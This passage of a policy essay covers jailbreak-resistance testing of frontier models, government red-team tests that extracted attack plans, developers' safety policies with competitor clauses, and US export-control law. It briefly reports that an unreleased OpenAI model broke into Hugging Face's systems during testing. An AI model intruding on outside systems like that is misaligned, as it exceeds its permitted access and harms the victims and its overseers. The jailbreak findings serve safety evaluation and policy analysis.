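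Gemini and Grok, which were among the weaker models, resisted requests about biology much better than those about chemical weapons or explosives. In an interview on Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said that developers had started with biology, partly because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that safeguards take about a year to get ready for use. Ten of the expert's jailbreaks were universal in biology for Grok 4.3, and none were for the newer Grok 4.5, which did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other areas. A developer can evidently improve its safeguards in one area and neglect the rest, so a regulator should compare safeguards area by area.

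#### Limits of the test

A model can pass this test and still have a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 and found none, but the UK's AI Security Institute had found one within six hours. OpenAI may have fixed it in the meantime. The results probably also differ because FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker learns from each refusal and adjusts the next attempt. Gleave estimates that a determined expert can break Anthropic's or OpenAI's safeguards in weeks.

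The numbers are also somewhat uncertain. If the random jailbreaks are a fair sample, finding none among 1,000 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. In a check of 600 responses, the automated graders also missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers identified. A jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests could therefore score below 75% and not count. Timm and colleagues argue that such errors don't change the comparison between models, which is plausible given the size of the gap.

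The graders checked whether an answer was specific and on topic, but not whether it was accurate enough to help a real attacker. The researchers tested the models in chat, not as agents. They tested no open-weight models for the leaderboard, because FAR.AI is still working out a fair standard for them.

### The June 2026 order under this rule

A state-of-the-art standard would very probably not have restricted Fable 5. The leaderboard can't prove this, because FAR.AI tested the model in the week of July 13, after Anthropic had added its new classifier. But that classifier targets requests about code, so it is unlikely to explain the results for chemical weapons or explosives. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5's fallback model, and the bug bounty before the launch found none for Fable 5.

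The same standard would also have applied to models that the government did not restrict. FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 in the week of June 29, when Fable 5 became available again, and found universal jailbreaks for both. Officials didn't have these results on June 12. To apply the standard quickly, they would have needed an up-to-date comparison of models' safeguards before Amazon's report arrived.

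Applying a state-of-the-art standard to the jailbreak itself has a stranger result. Anthropic's new classifier blocks requests that its competitors' models answer freely. Read strictly, the standard would now require OpenAI and the others to block such requests too, because Anthropic has shown that it can be done. That would be a poor result, because the jailbreak's output was so basic that blocking it would hardly hinder attackers, but would deprive programmers of help with repairing their software.

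When Hand required radios, he considered what the precaution cost and how much protection it gave. A regulator should do the same and not treat the strictest safeguard as the best one. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, recommends that developers publish how often their safeguards block harmless requests as well as how easily people can bypass them. The leaderboard ranks models only by how hard they are to jailbreak, so a developer could improve its position by blocking more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Gleave once asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and the safeguards treated it as a biology question and passed it to the weaker model.

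None of this rebuts the officials' argument based on Fable 5's greater capability, because a rule about safeguards alone doesn't address how much harm a failure would do. Under a two-step rule like the Clean Air Act's, the officials could have accepted that Anthropic's safeguards were the best available and still argued that the remaining risk was too high. They would then have had to say what level of risk was acceptable.

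### Objections and replies

Even the best safeguards may not be good enough. *Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In spring 2026, investigators got a workable plan for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid from each of them in less than 12 hours. The safeguards reacted, sometimes by suspending accounts, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. If all four had used equally good safeguards, a state-of-the-art standard would have restricted none of them.

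The tests predate Fable 5, and the GAO noted that the information in the plans wasn't new. Still, they show why the later risk review matters. But that review needs risk estimates, and the first step was attractive because those estimates were lacking. GovAI's report offers a partial solution, which is to require stronger safeguards as a model becomes more capable of helping with biological weapons. A regulator can do that without knowing the probability of an attack, though it still has to decide how much stronger the safeguards must be.

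A leading developer might also use the standard against its competitors by adopting a safeguard that only it can afford or knows how to build, then urging the regulator to require it of everyone. Parts of the Clean Air Act make this harder. For existing factories, the EPA averages several of the best performers, so no single company sets the limit. It also excludes factories that first reached the strictest level of control in the 18 months before it proposes the limit, which gives others time to catch up.

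An AI regulator would need a shorter exclusion period. According to Timm and colleagues, Anthropic deployed its constitutional classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed its layered defenses with ChatGPT Agent that July. An 18-month exclusion would have ruled out both as examples of best practice in July 2026. FAR.AI deals with the problem more directly by requiring that several developers already use a defense and that its workings be public. The standard then lags behind the leading developer, so a company that makes a breakthrough keeps its advantage for a while.

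Small developers may be unable to match the best safeguards. The strongest ones in FAR.AI's test had taken more than a year of work, and a startup may not have the time or staff for that. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA hold smaller polluters to "generally available" technologies or practices instead of the best ones. This makes sense for air pollution because a small source usually emits less, but it makes less sense for AI, where a company of ten with a very capable model could give an attacker as much help as a company of thousands. A regulator that wants to go easier on some developers should choose them by what their models can do rather than by how many staff they have. A lack of staff also doesn't explain the July results, since Google, which makes Gemini, has plenty of engineers.

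Open-weight developers have a harder problem than small ones. Gleave said FAR.AI had never needed more than a few hours to break a new open-weight model, though he is hopeful about removing dangerous material from the training data, which OpenAI did for its gpt-oss models. A regulator could compare open-weight models only with the best of their kind, much as the EPA treats different types of factory separately. But attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards in any category, so a separate category is only safe for models whose abilities are limited enough.

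A list of required safeguards goes out of date. The EPA must review its technology standards at least every eight years, and it considers whether newer methods are efficient and cheap enough to justify a tighter limit. In AI, defenses that were new in May 2025 were part of a proposed minimum 14 months later. FAR.AI plans to revise its standard as attacks and defenses change. A regulator can also require a result rather than a specific method, as the EPA does with emission levels, so that a developer with a better method doesn't have to install an obsolete one.

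The models change too. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes repeated tests with 542 biology prompts. SecureBio repeats the tests because the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most scores stayed flat between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. A developer could therefore pass a test at launch and fail it a month later, or the reverse, so regulators would have to repeat the tests.

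Frequent revisions make the standard less predictable. A developer that met it in July might fail in December only because its competitors improved. The Clean Air Act reduces this problem for existing factories, which can get up to two years after a risk review to install the controls they need. For AI, a delay of a few months might be reasonable for a weakness that takes weeks of expert work to exploit, but it would be hard to defend for one that costs $58 to find.

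## Clauses in developers' safety policies that depend on competitors

Developers already apply relative limits to themselves. Before the June order, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published safety policies with competitor clauses, which make some of a developer's own requirements depend on what other developers do. These clauses can matter beyond the company that wrote them, because developers' policies have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

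### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on models that could cause severe harm, tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open up new ones. OpenAI promises to have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it promises to have them during development too.

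The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains an exception. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), states that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". According to the framework, such a release could raise the risk in the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would do less to reduce it. OpenAI is using the argument that attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and applying it to its own future decisions.

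OpenAI must meet four conditions before it lowers a requirement. It must first "rigorously confirm" that a competitor has developed or released such a system, so a forecast that one will isn't enough. This partly addresses Koessler and colleagues' concern that developers will take more risk because they expect their competitors to.

OpenAI must also acknowledge publicly that it is making the adjustment. The framework doesn't specify how much detail the company has to give.

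The adjustment must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's. An adjustment can meet the second condition and still raise the overall risk considerably. Suppose developer A has such a clause and its model gives dangerous help in 2 of every million harmful attempts, while developer C's model does so in 40. If 90% of harmful attempts go to A's model and 10% to C's, attackers get help about 6 times per million attempts. If A then loosens its safeguards until its model fails 20 times per million, A is still twice as protective as C, but attackers get help 22 times per million attempts, nearly four times as often as before. If every attacker had already switched to C's model, A's change would have added no risk. OpenAI would therefore need to know which models attackers use, and the word "meaningfully"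 leaves OpenAI to decide how much extra risk is too much.

The clause requires A to stay more protective than C, the least careful developer, so A could never reach C's 40 failures per million. The clause therefore can't produce endless baseline drift by itself, but C can raise the limit by becoming less safe.

OpenAI also considers competitors in its ordinary release decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that recommends whether safeguards are good enough, has to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence about other developers' safeguards. This part of the framework does not include the four conditions. The group could therefore give some weight to a competitor's weak safeguards every time it judges a model, without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing anything.

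#### Whether OpenAI has used it

OpenAI is not known to have used the clause, though by July 2026 it might have had grounds to try. In tests that month, FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If either competitor's model had High capability by OpenAI's definition, OpenAI could have argued that another developer had released such a system without comparable safeguards.

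Instead, OpenAI's requirements became stricter that summer. During internal testing, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached Critical capability in cybersecurity. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes new monitoring that checks every token a model produces and uses about 20% extra computing power. OpenAI made it mandatory for an important stage of training its most capable models. A competitor that skips such monitoring saves that computing power, which might tempt a company to use the clause.

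OpenAI was still applying its existing framework on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Four weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify its new practices. The new framework might omit the competitor clause.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

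The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set an absolute rule. It defined levels of capability and the protections that each level required. As GovAI explains, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.0, from October 2024, gave the company more flexibility in choosing protections but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In a footnote, however, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk.

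Anthropic gave up the commitment itself in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever others do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are more ambitious, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The same division remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. These are three of its four capability thresholds, in shortened form:

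| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve its existing protections, including classifiers | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on detecting such threats | Make it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers can reliably jailbreak the model or misuse a stolen copy |
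| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Run ambitious security projects, log and analyze all critical development work, and assess models for dangerous tendencies | Make a strong case that neither state-backed users nor company insiders can use the model to cause a catastrophe |

The fourth threshold concerns AI systems in a position to carry out catastrophic sabotage. None of the four thresholds covers hacking, so Anthropic could not have used this policy to decide how to respond to Amazon's report.

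For known weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously, though it doesn't guarantee this. Its plan and its recommendation differ more for automated AI research. The plan is mostly a list of work to be done, while the recommendation describes how safe the result should be, so Anthropic could finish all the work and still fall short of what it thinks the industry needs.

#### The appendix on competitors

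An appendix describes when Anthropic will hold itself to the higher standard. Its two strongest commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly largely because of automation, that suggests even greater acceleration will follow.

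| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
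| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix therefore mixes the three kinds of threshold. A company with a clear lead must meet a standard that doesn't depend on anyone else's safety, which is close to an absolute threshold, while a company whose competitors are careful must do at least as well as they do. The commitment on better safeguards is a mild state-of-the-art standard, and its cost condition resembles Judge Hand's reasoning about radios. If OpenAI's new monitoring were much better than Anthropic's, Anthropic would have to try to match it, provided it could do so using about the same 20% of extra computing power.

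The appendix doesn't cover the case where Anthropic and two competitors all have highly capable models and one competitor is careless. Neither promise to delay applies in this case, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor has strong safety measures. The same is true if there are more competitors and only one is careless. Anthropic must still carry out its own plans, and it clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. That month it held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release because of the model's hacking skills, for which the policy has no threshold.

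Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies also have different defaults when little is known about competitors. OpenAI's strict rule has a conditional exception, so the rule stays in force without confirmation that a competitor has been careless. Anthropic starts from a more modest rule and adds promises to delay, which take effect only with clear or strong evidence about competitors. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation applies and will have to use its best judgment. Frontier developers keep much of their work secret, so I expect this uncertainty to be common and usually to favor going ahead under Anthropic's policy.

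#### When marginal risk decides

Anthropic's policy has stricter procedures for decisions that rely on comparisons with competitors. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If the company finds that AI systems like its own create a high risk across the industry, but justifies going ahead partly because it adds little to that risk, the report must explain how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how much the comparison affected its conclusion. The report must also describe any benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

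Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve it too. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its marginal contribution is small. These rules make it harder for the company to use a small marginal contribution to hide a dangerous level of absolute risk, but they don't specify what level would be too high.

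Anthropic compares its models' risks with those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". For a company, the risks from competitors' models are unavoidable because it can't switch those models off. Regulators often can, so they may be wrong to accept an argument that is reasonable in Anthropic's risk report.

### Comparisons hidden in the thresholds

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommends some protections for the industry as a whole, because they benefit society much less if only one company adopts them. The company added that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to announce a change or to stay more protective than a careless competitor.

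Meta's framework from the same month included the comparison in its definition of the critical level. A model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a strict reading, two models with the same dangerous ability could each fall below the critical level because neither was unique, so Meta wouldn't need a separate competitor clause to excuse the second one.

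Some thresholds compare a model with older tools instead. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate policy from May 2026 for complying with AI laws, sets a threshold based on whether a model gives novices meaningful help towards known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The baseline for Anthropic's threshold on new weapons is similarly a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. These baselines are fixed, so a dangerous model that a competitor releases in 2026 doesn't loosen the thresholds.

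OpenAI's two policies also treat excessive risk differently. Under the governance framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, this rule makes no exception for cases where competitors are careless. OpenAI apparently could leave out this exception when describing how it meets its legal obligations, although "acceptable" gives it plenty of room for judgment there too.

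### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic defends its policy change as a response to a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on several developers. If one pauses to build better protections while others carry on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence how the technology develops. Anthropic conceded in both February and July that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

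*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling its pace. By September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had all said that development needed to slow down. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) point out that any of the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but the industry's proposals depend on mutual action and, to some extent, regulation.

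The fear of losing the lead is a stronger argument against pausing training than against keeping safeguards on a finished product. A company that stops training for a year may well fall behind. A company that keeps a good classifier on its model loses some computing power and inconveniences some programmers, but it can keep developing new models. Fable 5's wide safety margin, for example, did not stop Anthropic from releasing Fable 5.2 five months later. OpenAI's clause is about lowering safeguards, so the argument supports it less well than it supports Anthropic's refusal to promise a pause. OpenAI's better defense is that its safeguards achieve little when attackers can use other companies' models.

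A pause can also be short. In August 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of training for about two weeks and put its largest frontier training run on hold, as Constantin reports. The company said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but it was still releasing leading models in November. This is evidence that a frontier developer can briefly stop some of its work and remain competitive. We can infer little from it about a pause that lasts a year or until a hard safety problem is solved.

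*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends an intermediate option in reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued against unilateral pauses. One company would stop its research on more capable models, set its own terms for the pause, and move its staff to safety research and products. It would resume training if its pause didn't lead others to pause too. This plan avoids most of the danger that Anthropic describes, because the company doesn't give its competitors an unlimited head start. The company would still lose some time, and competitors might wait for it to end the pause.

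Irving also doubts that companies would find it easier to promise a pause that depends on their competitors than to pause by themselves. A conditional promise requires them to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing and how they will respond, which he thinks companies seldom do. This is a serious problem for Anthropic's appendix. Its promises to delay look demanding, but someone inside the company would have to declare that the evidence was clear enough to stop when a model was ready and competitors were close behind.

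Competitor clauses can also prevent careful companies from reassuring each other. If two developers each promise to be careful only once the other has shown strong safety measures, both can wait indefinitely without breaking their promises. Anthropic hopes that developers who prove their safety publicly will avoid this, and its own plans give competitors something to observe in the meantime. GovAI's text and Fortune (2025) show that people outside the companies noticed both changes quickly, although noticing a change in a policy's wording is much easier than checking whether a company is following it. Fortune reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after OpenAI published it.

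### Whether outsiders could tell

An outsider who wanted to check these clauses could test some of the conditions but not others:

| Condition | What an outsider can check | What remains hidden or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a competitor lacks comparable safeguards | How easily released models can be jailbroken | Unreleased models, and what OpenAI counts as comparable |
| OpenAI: overall risk does not meaningfully rise | Very little | How attackers choose between models |
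| OpenAI: its safeguards stay more protective | Test results for both companies' models | Small differences between strong safeguards |
| Anthropic: it has a clear lead | Scores of released models | What competitors are about to finish |
| Anthropic: all relevant competitors have strong safety arguments | The arguments they publish | Redacted evidence |
| Anthropic: a better safeguard is available at similar cost | How well the safeguard works | What it would cost each company |

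Outsiders can now use FAR.AI's leaderboard to distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones, but not to distinguish between the two strongest models. If OpenAI claimed to be slightly more protective than Anthropic, outsiders could check the claim only with the supporting information that OpenAI's clause requires it to share.

If OpenAI has made no public announcement, it may never have used the clause, or it may have allowed for competitors' weak safeguards in its ordinary release decisions, which don't require an announcement. The framework also lets OpenAI judge whether overall risk has risen. Without a published number for the safeguards it requires, outsiders would struggle to notice if OpenAI lowered them.

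Anthropic's policy provides for better outside checks in some cases. External reviewers see nearly unredacted risk reports, cannot have a financial stake in the company and can publish their criticism. They could therefore examine a comparison with competitors that the public can't see. But the policy requires such a review only if the report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. A separate annual review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether it made the right decision.

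The conditions can also change. Anthropic clarified the threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and revised it in July, so that a steady overall rate of progress would not cross it even if AI tools were making research dramatically faster than it would be without them. Anthropic published both changes and its reasons. Still, the promises to delay depend on that threshold, so an outsider has to follow its definition as well as the progress of every major competitor. Anthropic could make this easier by stating in each risk report which of the appendix's situations it believes it is in, and why.

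OpenAI's latest proposal would rely less on such comparisons. As ai-today.org describes it, developers would agree on common limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and each would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing the next limit. Each company would then know what its competitors had to do, and outsiders could hold them all to the same rule. OpenAI has not specified where the first limit should be or how a developer would show that its safeguards were adequate.

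## Legal limits on restricting one developer and not its competitors

Part of Anthropic's complaint in June 2026 was that a government should treat like cases alike. Under this principle, officials who know that two developers' models pose the same risk may not restrict one and leave the other on sale unless they have a relevant reason that applies to only one of them. Restricting both models or neither would satisfy the principle.

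Selective enforcement occurs when an agency applies a rule to one party but not to others in the same position. US courts usually tolerate it, within limits. A speeding driver, for example, still has to pay the fine even if the police let faster drivers go. The usual justification is that an agency with a small staff could never enforce anything if it had to catch every offender at once.

### Stopping one offender before the others

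In the 1950s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, ordered two companies to stop illegally charging customers different prices. Both asked for a delay until the FTC had stopped their competitors too. Moog Industries said it would suffer serious financial loss, and C. E. Niehoff & Co. said it would have to close. One federal appeals court refused Moog's request, and another granted Niehoff's.

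In *Moog Industries, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against both companies. It held that the FTC was best placed to judge whether competitors were doing the same thing, whether to deal with them together, and how to use its limited money and staff. The Court said that courts should overrule such a decision only for a "patent abuse of discretion", and shouldn't consider the argument if the company never raised it with the agency.

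Nine years later, Universal-Rundle, a maker of plumbing fixtures, made the same argument with more evidence. The FTC had ordered it to stop discriminating between competing customers by giving truckload buyers discounts averaging about 10%. The company said that its main competitors gave truckload discounts of about 18%, that most of them were larger, and that they were profitable while it was losing money. An appeals court told the FTC to investigate the whole industry before enforcing the order. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Federal Trade Commission v. Universal-Rundle Corp.* (1967). It said the FTC would not necessarily have to postpone enforcement even if every competitor were breaking the law in the same way. But it also said the FTC had no "unbridled power" to bring cases that would "arbitrarily destroy one of many law violators in an industry".

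Universal-Rundle lost partly because it had shown that its competitors gave the same truckload discount, but not that their discounts did the same harm. The discount was legal in itself but became illegal when it harmed competition, for example because smaller customers couldn't afford a truckload and had to compete with customers who could. Officials could similarly answer Anthropic that even if the same jailbreak works on several models, it does more harm on the most capable one.

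In other ways, these cases help the government less than they seem to. The principle that other companies' violations are no excuse applies only to a company that has itself broken the law. The FTC had found, after formal proceedings, that each company had broken a statute, and the complaint against Universal-Rundle was pending for four years. Nobody had found that Anthropic broke any law by releasing Fable 5, and officials had tested the model beforehand.

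### Similar products and single targets

A group of companies had more success against the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1997. Four manufacturers were developing injectable microbubbles that make ultrasound images of the heart clearer. The FDA was reviewing three of the products as drugs and the fourth, from Molecular Biosystems, as a medical device, which required much less testing. The other three companies faced millions of dollars in extra costs, and Molecular Biosystems was about to reach the market first.

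In *Bracco Diagnostics, Inc. v. Shalala* (1997), Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found the products "identical in all material respects", and the FDA had offered no evidence otherwise. Friedman accepted that the FDA could probably regulate such products as either drugs or devices, but it couldn't treat similar products differently "for no apparent reason". He stopped the review of all four products until the FDA had answered the companies' petitions.

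The FDA then treated the products equally by putting them all on the stricter track. In July 1997 its deputy commissioner announced that it would regulate them as drugs, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA resolves ultrasound imbroglio, will regulate contrast agents as drugs*. The judge lifted the injunction on August 5. If an AI developer won on the same argument, the government might likewise restrict its competitors' models and leave its own offline. If the shared flaw were minor, users would then be worse off than before the lawsuit.

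A regulator also needs legal power over every product to restrict them equally. FDA Law Blog's *Court Decides FDA Can't Regulate Device as Drug* (2019) describes a later case in which the FDA cited the microbubble ruling to argue that it could choose to regulate devices as drugs. The court disagreed because Congress had never given the agency that much freedom.

Fable 5 resembles the microbubbles more than the plumbing discounts in one respect, because it was a lawful product and the dispute was over which standard to apply to it. But Friedman's ruling was preliminary, and the FDA had not tried to distinguish the products in his case, whereas the government distinguished Fable 5 from its competitors by its capability.

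The Constitution also protects people whom a government singles out. Grace Olech and her husband asked the village of Willowbrook, Illinois, to connect their home to the water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot-wide strip of land for access, although it required only 15 feet from other owners. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court held that Olech could sue as a "class of one", without belonging to a racial, religious or other group that had suffered discrimination. She had to show that the village had intentionally treated her differently from others in a similar position and that it had no rational basis for doing so.

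Olech also said the village was punishing her for an earlier lawsuit. The majority didn't consider that theory because the unexplained demand was enough for her claim to proceed. Justice Stephen Breyer thought the alleged ill will mattered, since without it any ordinary zoning mistake might become a constitutional case. His concern applies to AI regulation too, because an official who misreads a safety test may treat a company wrongly without ill will.

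*Olech* involved a local government and the Fourteenth Amendment. Courts apply similar equal-protection principles to federal agencies through the Fifth Amendment, so a developer could try a class-of-one claim against the Commerce Department. In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that public employees cannot bring class-of-one claims, and it distinguished the government's role as regulator from its role as manager of its own operations. By that reasoning, an AI company has a better chance of challenging a restriction on its sales to the public than an agency's decision to stop buying from it.

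| Case | What a developer would have to prove | Weakness in Anthropic's case |
|---|---|---|
| *Moog* and *Universal-Rundle* | It raised the point with the agency, competitors do the same harm, and acting against it alone is a patent abuse of discretion | Its model was probably more capable, and the order kept two products off the market for less than three weeks |
| *Bracco* | The products are alike in every way that matters, and the agency has no legitimate reason to treat them differently | The government gave a reason, and this kind of review doesn't cover export controls |
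| *Olech* | Officials intentionally treated it differently from others in the same position, with no rational basis | A court would probably accept greater capability as a rational basis |

A developer could show that restricting it alone was bad policy and still lose under all of these tests, because none of them requires the government to make the best decision.

### Export controls by letter

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of June 12 was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to privately tell a company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The department has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Broader public restrictions have often followed.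 A letter to one company can therefore lead to a general policy, although a restriction covering every foreign national in the world had no precedent.

One provision Lutnick cited fits such a broad order poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the provision covers exports for military-intelligence use in certain countries, including Russia and China. Lutnick didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve, or why preventing them required excluding a Canadian programmer. He also cited a provision on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security, which sounds closer to the government's concerns.

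It is also unclear whether using an AI model counts as an export. A "deemed export" requires a release of technology or source code. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's source code or its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). The Commerce Department treats cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

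The government's best answer is distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this, so it would have trouble denying the danger. The Harvard essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the rules don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. This is a good argument about the present rules, but it doesn't show that distillation is harmless.

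The department also keeps a list of controlled items that applies to every exporter. A Biden-era rule would have added a category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. That category would have made it easier to treat developers alike, because anyone could have checked which other models met its description.

#### Why ordinary review doesn't apply

The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires federal agencies to announce new rules and consider objections before adopting them, and it lets courts strike down decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious". Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export-control decisions from most of the act, including the part on court review that Friedman relied on in the microbubble case. Anthropic therefore couldn't have used his reasoning directly against the June order, even if its competitors' models had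 been identical to its own.

Congress included a similar exemption in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which the National Academies described as the only major export-control statute of its time to have one. There is a case for giving export officials more freedom, because they may need to act before a shipment leaves and on the basis of secret intelligence. But Congress was thinking of goods and technical know-how going abroad, and in June officials used the same freedom to remove a consumer product from the American market.

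Jeffrey Kessler, the export-control chief, said at the July hearing that the order had not gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one, S&P Global reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but an "is informed" letter doesn't require their approval. Kessler said that the Commerce Department's testing center assesses the risks of frontier models, but he did not describe what it had found about Fable 5 before the order.

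#### Remedies that remain

A company can still argue that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them. Courts can hear this claim without the Administrative Procedure Act, but the company generally has to show that officials clearly exceeded their powers, not just that they decided poorly. The weak link between using a model and exporting it would support the company's argument.

A developer could still bring constitutional claims, because courts are reluctant to find that Congress has barred them unless the statute is very clear. It could make the equal-protection claim from *Olech*. If it believed officials were punishing it for its public statements or an earlier lawsuit, it could claim retaliation under the First Amendment, where the officials' motive is central. It might also argue that a model's answers are protected speech, though whether courts will agree is unsettled. A government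 that licenses speech has to provide clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and Lutnick's letter provided no published standard for getting a license.

The first lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which had built its legal-technology platform on Fable 5. The company sued the government in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claims that the government had exceeded its authority under the export-control statute and that Legion had a contractual right to use the model. Legion also argued that Fable 5 was "informational material", which a separate law on emergency economic powers protects from some restrictions.

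Lutnick withdrew the controls seven days later. Eighteen days is too short for most lawsuits, but it is a long time for a company whose product has stopped working. Courts sometimes hear a dispute that has already ended if it is likely to recur and too short-lived for a court to decide in time. Lutnick's power to reimpose the controls would help a developer argue for this exception. A developer could also ask a judge for an emergency order, but it would have to overcome the courts' usual deference to the government on national security.

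Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) gives a reason not to be too confident about the outcome. In March, some lawyers predicted that courts would strike down another government measure against Anthropic, the company's designation as a supply-chain risk. The designation was still in force in mid-June.

Anthropic got its models back by negotiating, which was much faster than a lawsuit. But no court ruled on whether the order was legal, so the next developer has no precedent to rely on.

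### Did officials single Anthropic out?

The suspicion that they did comes mainly from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over a contract to provide AI on classified systems. In February 2026, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that the government regards as a security threat. Anthropic sued in March, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), and named the Commerce Department among many defendants. Three months later, the head of the Commerce Department signed the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

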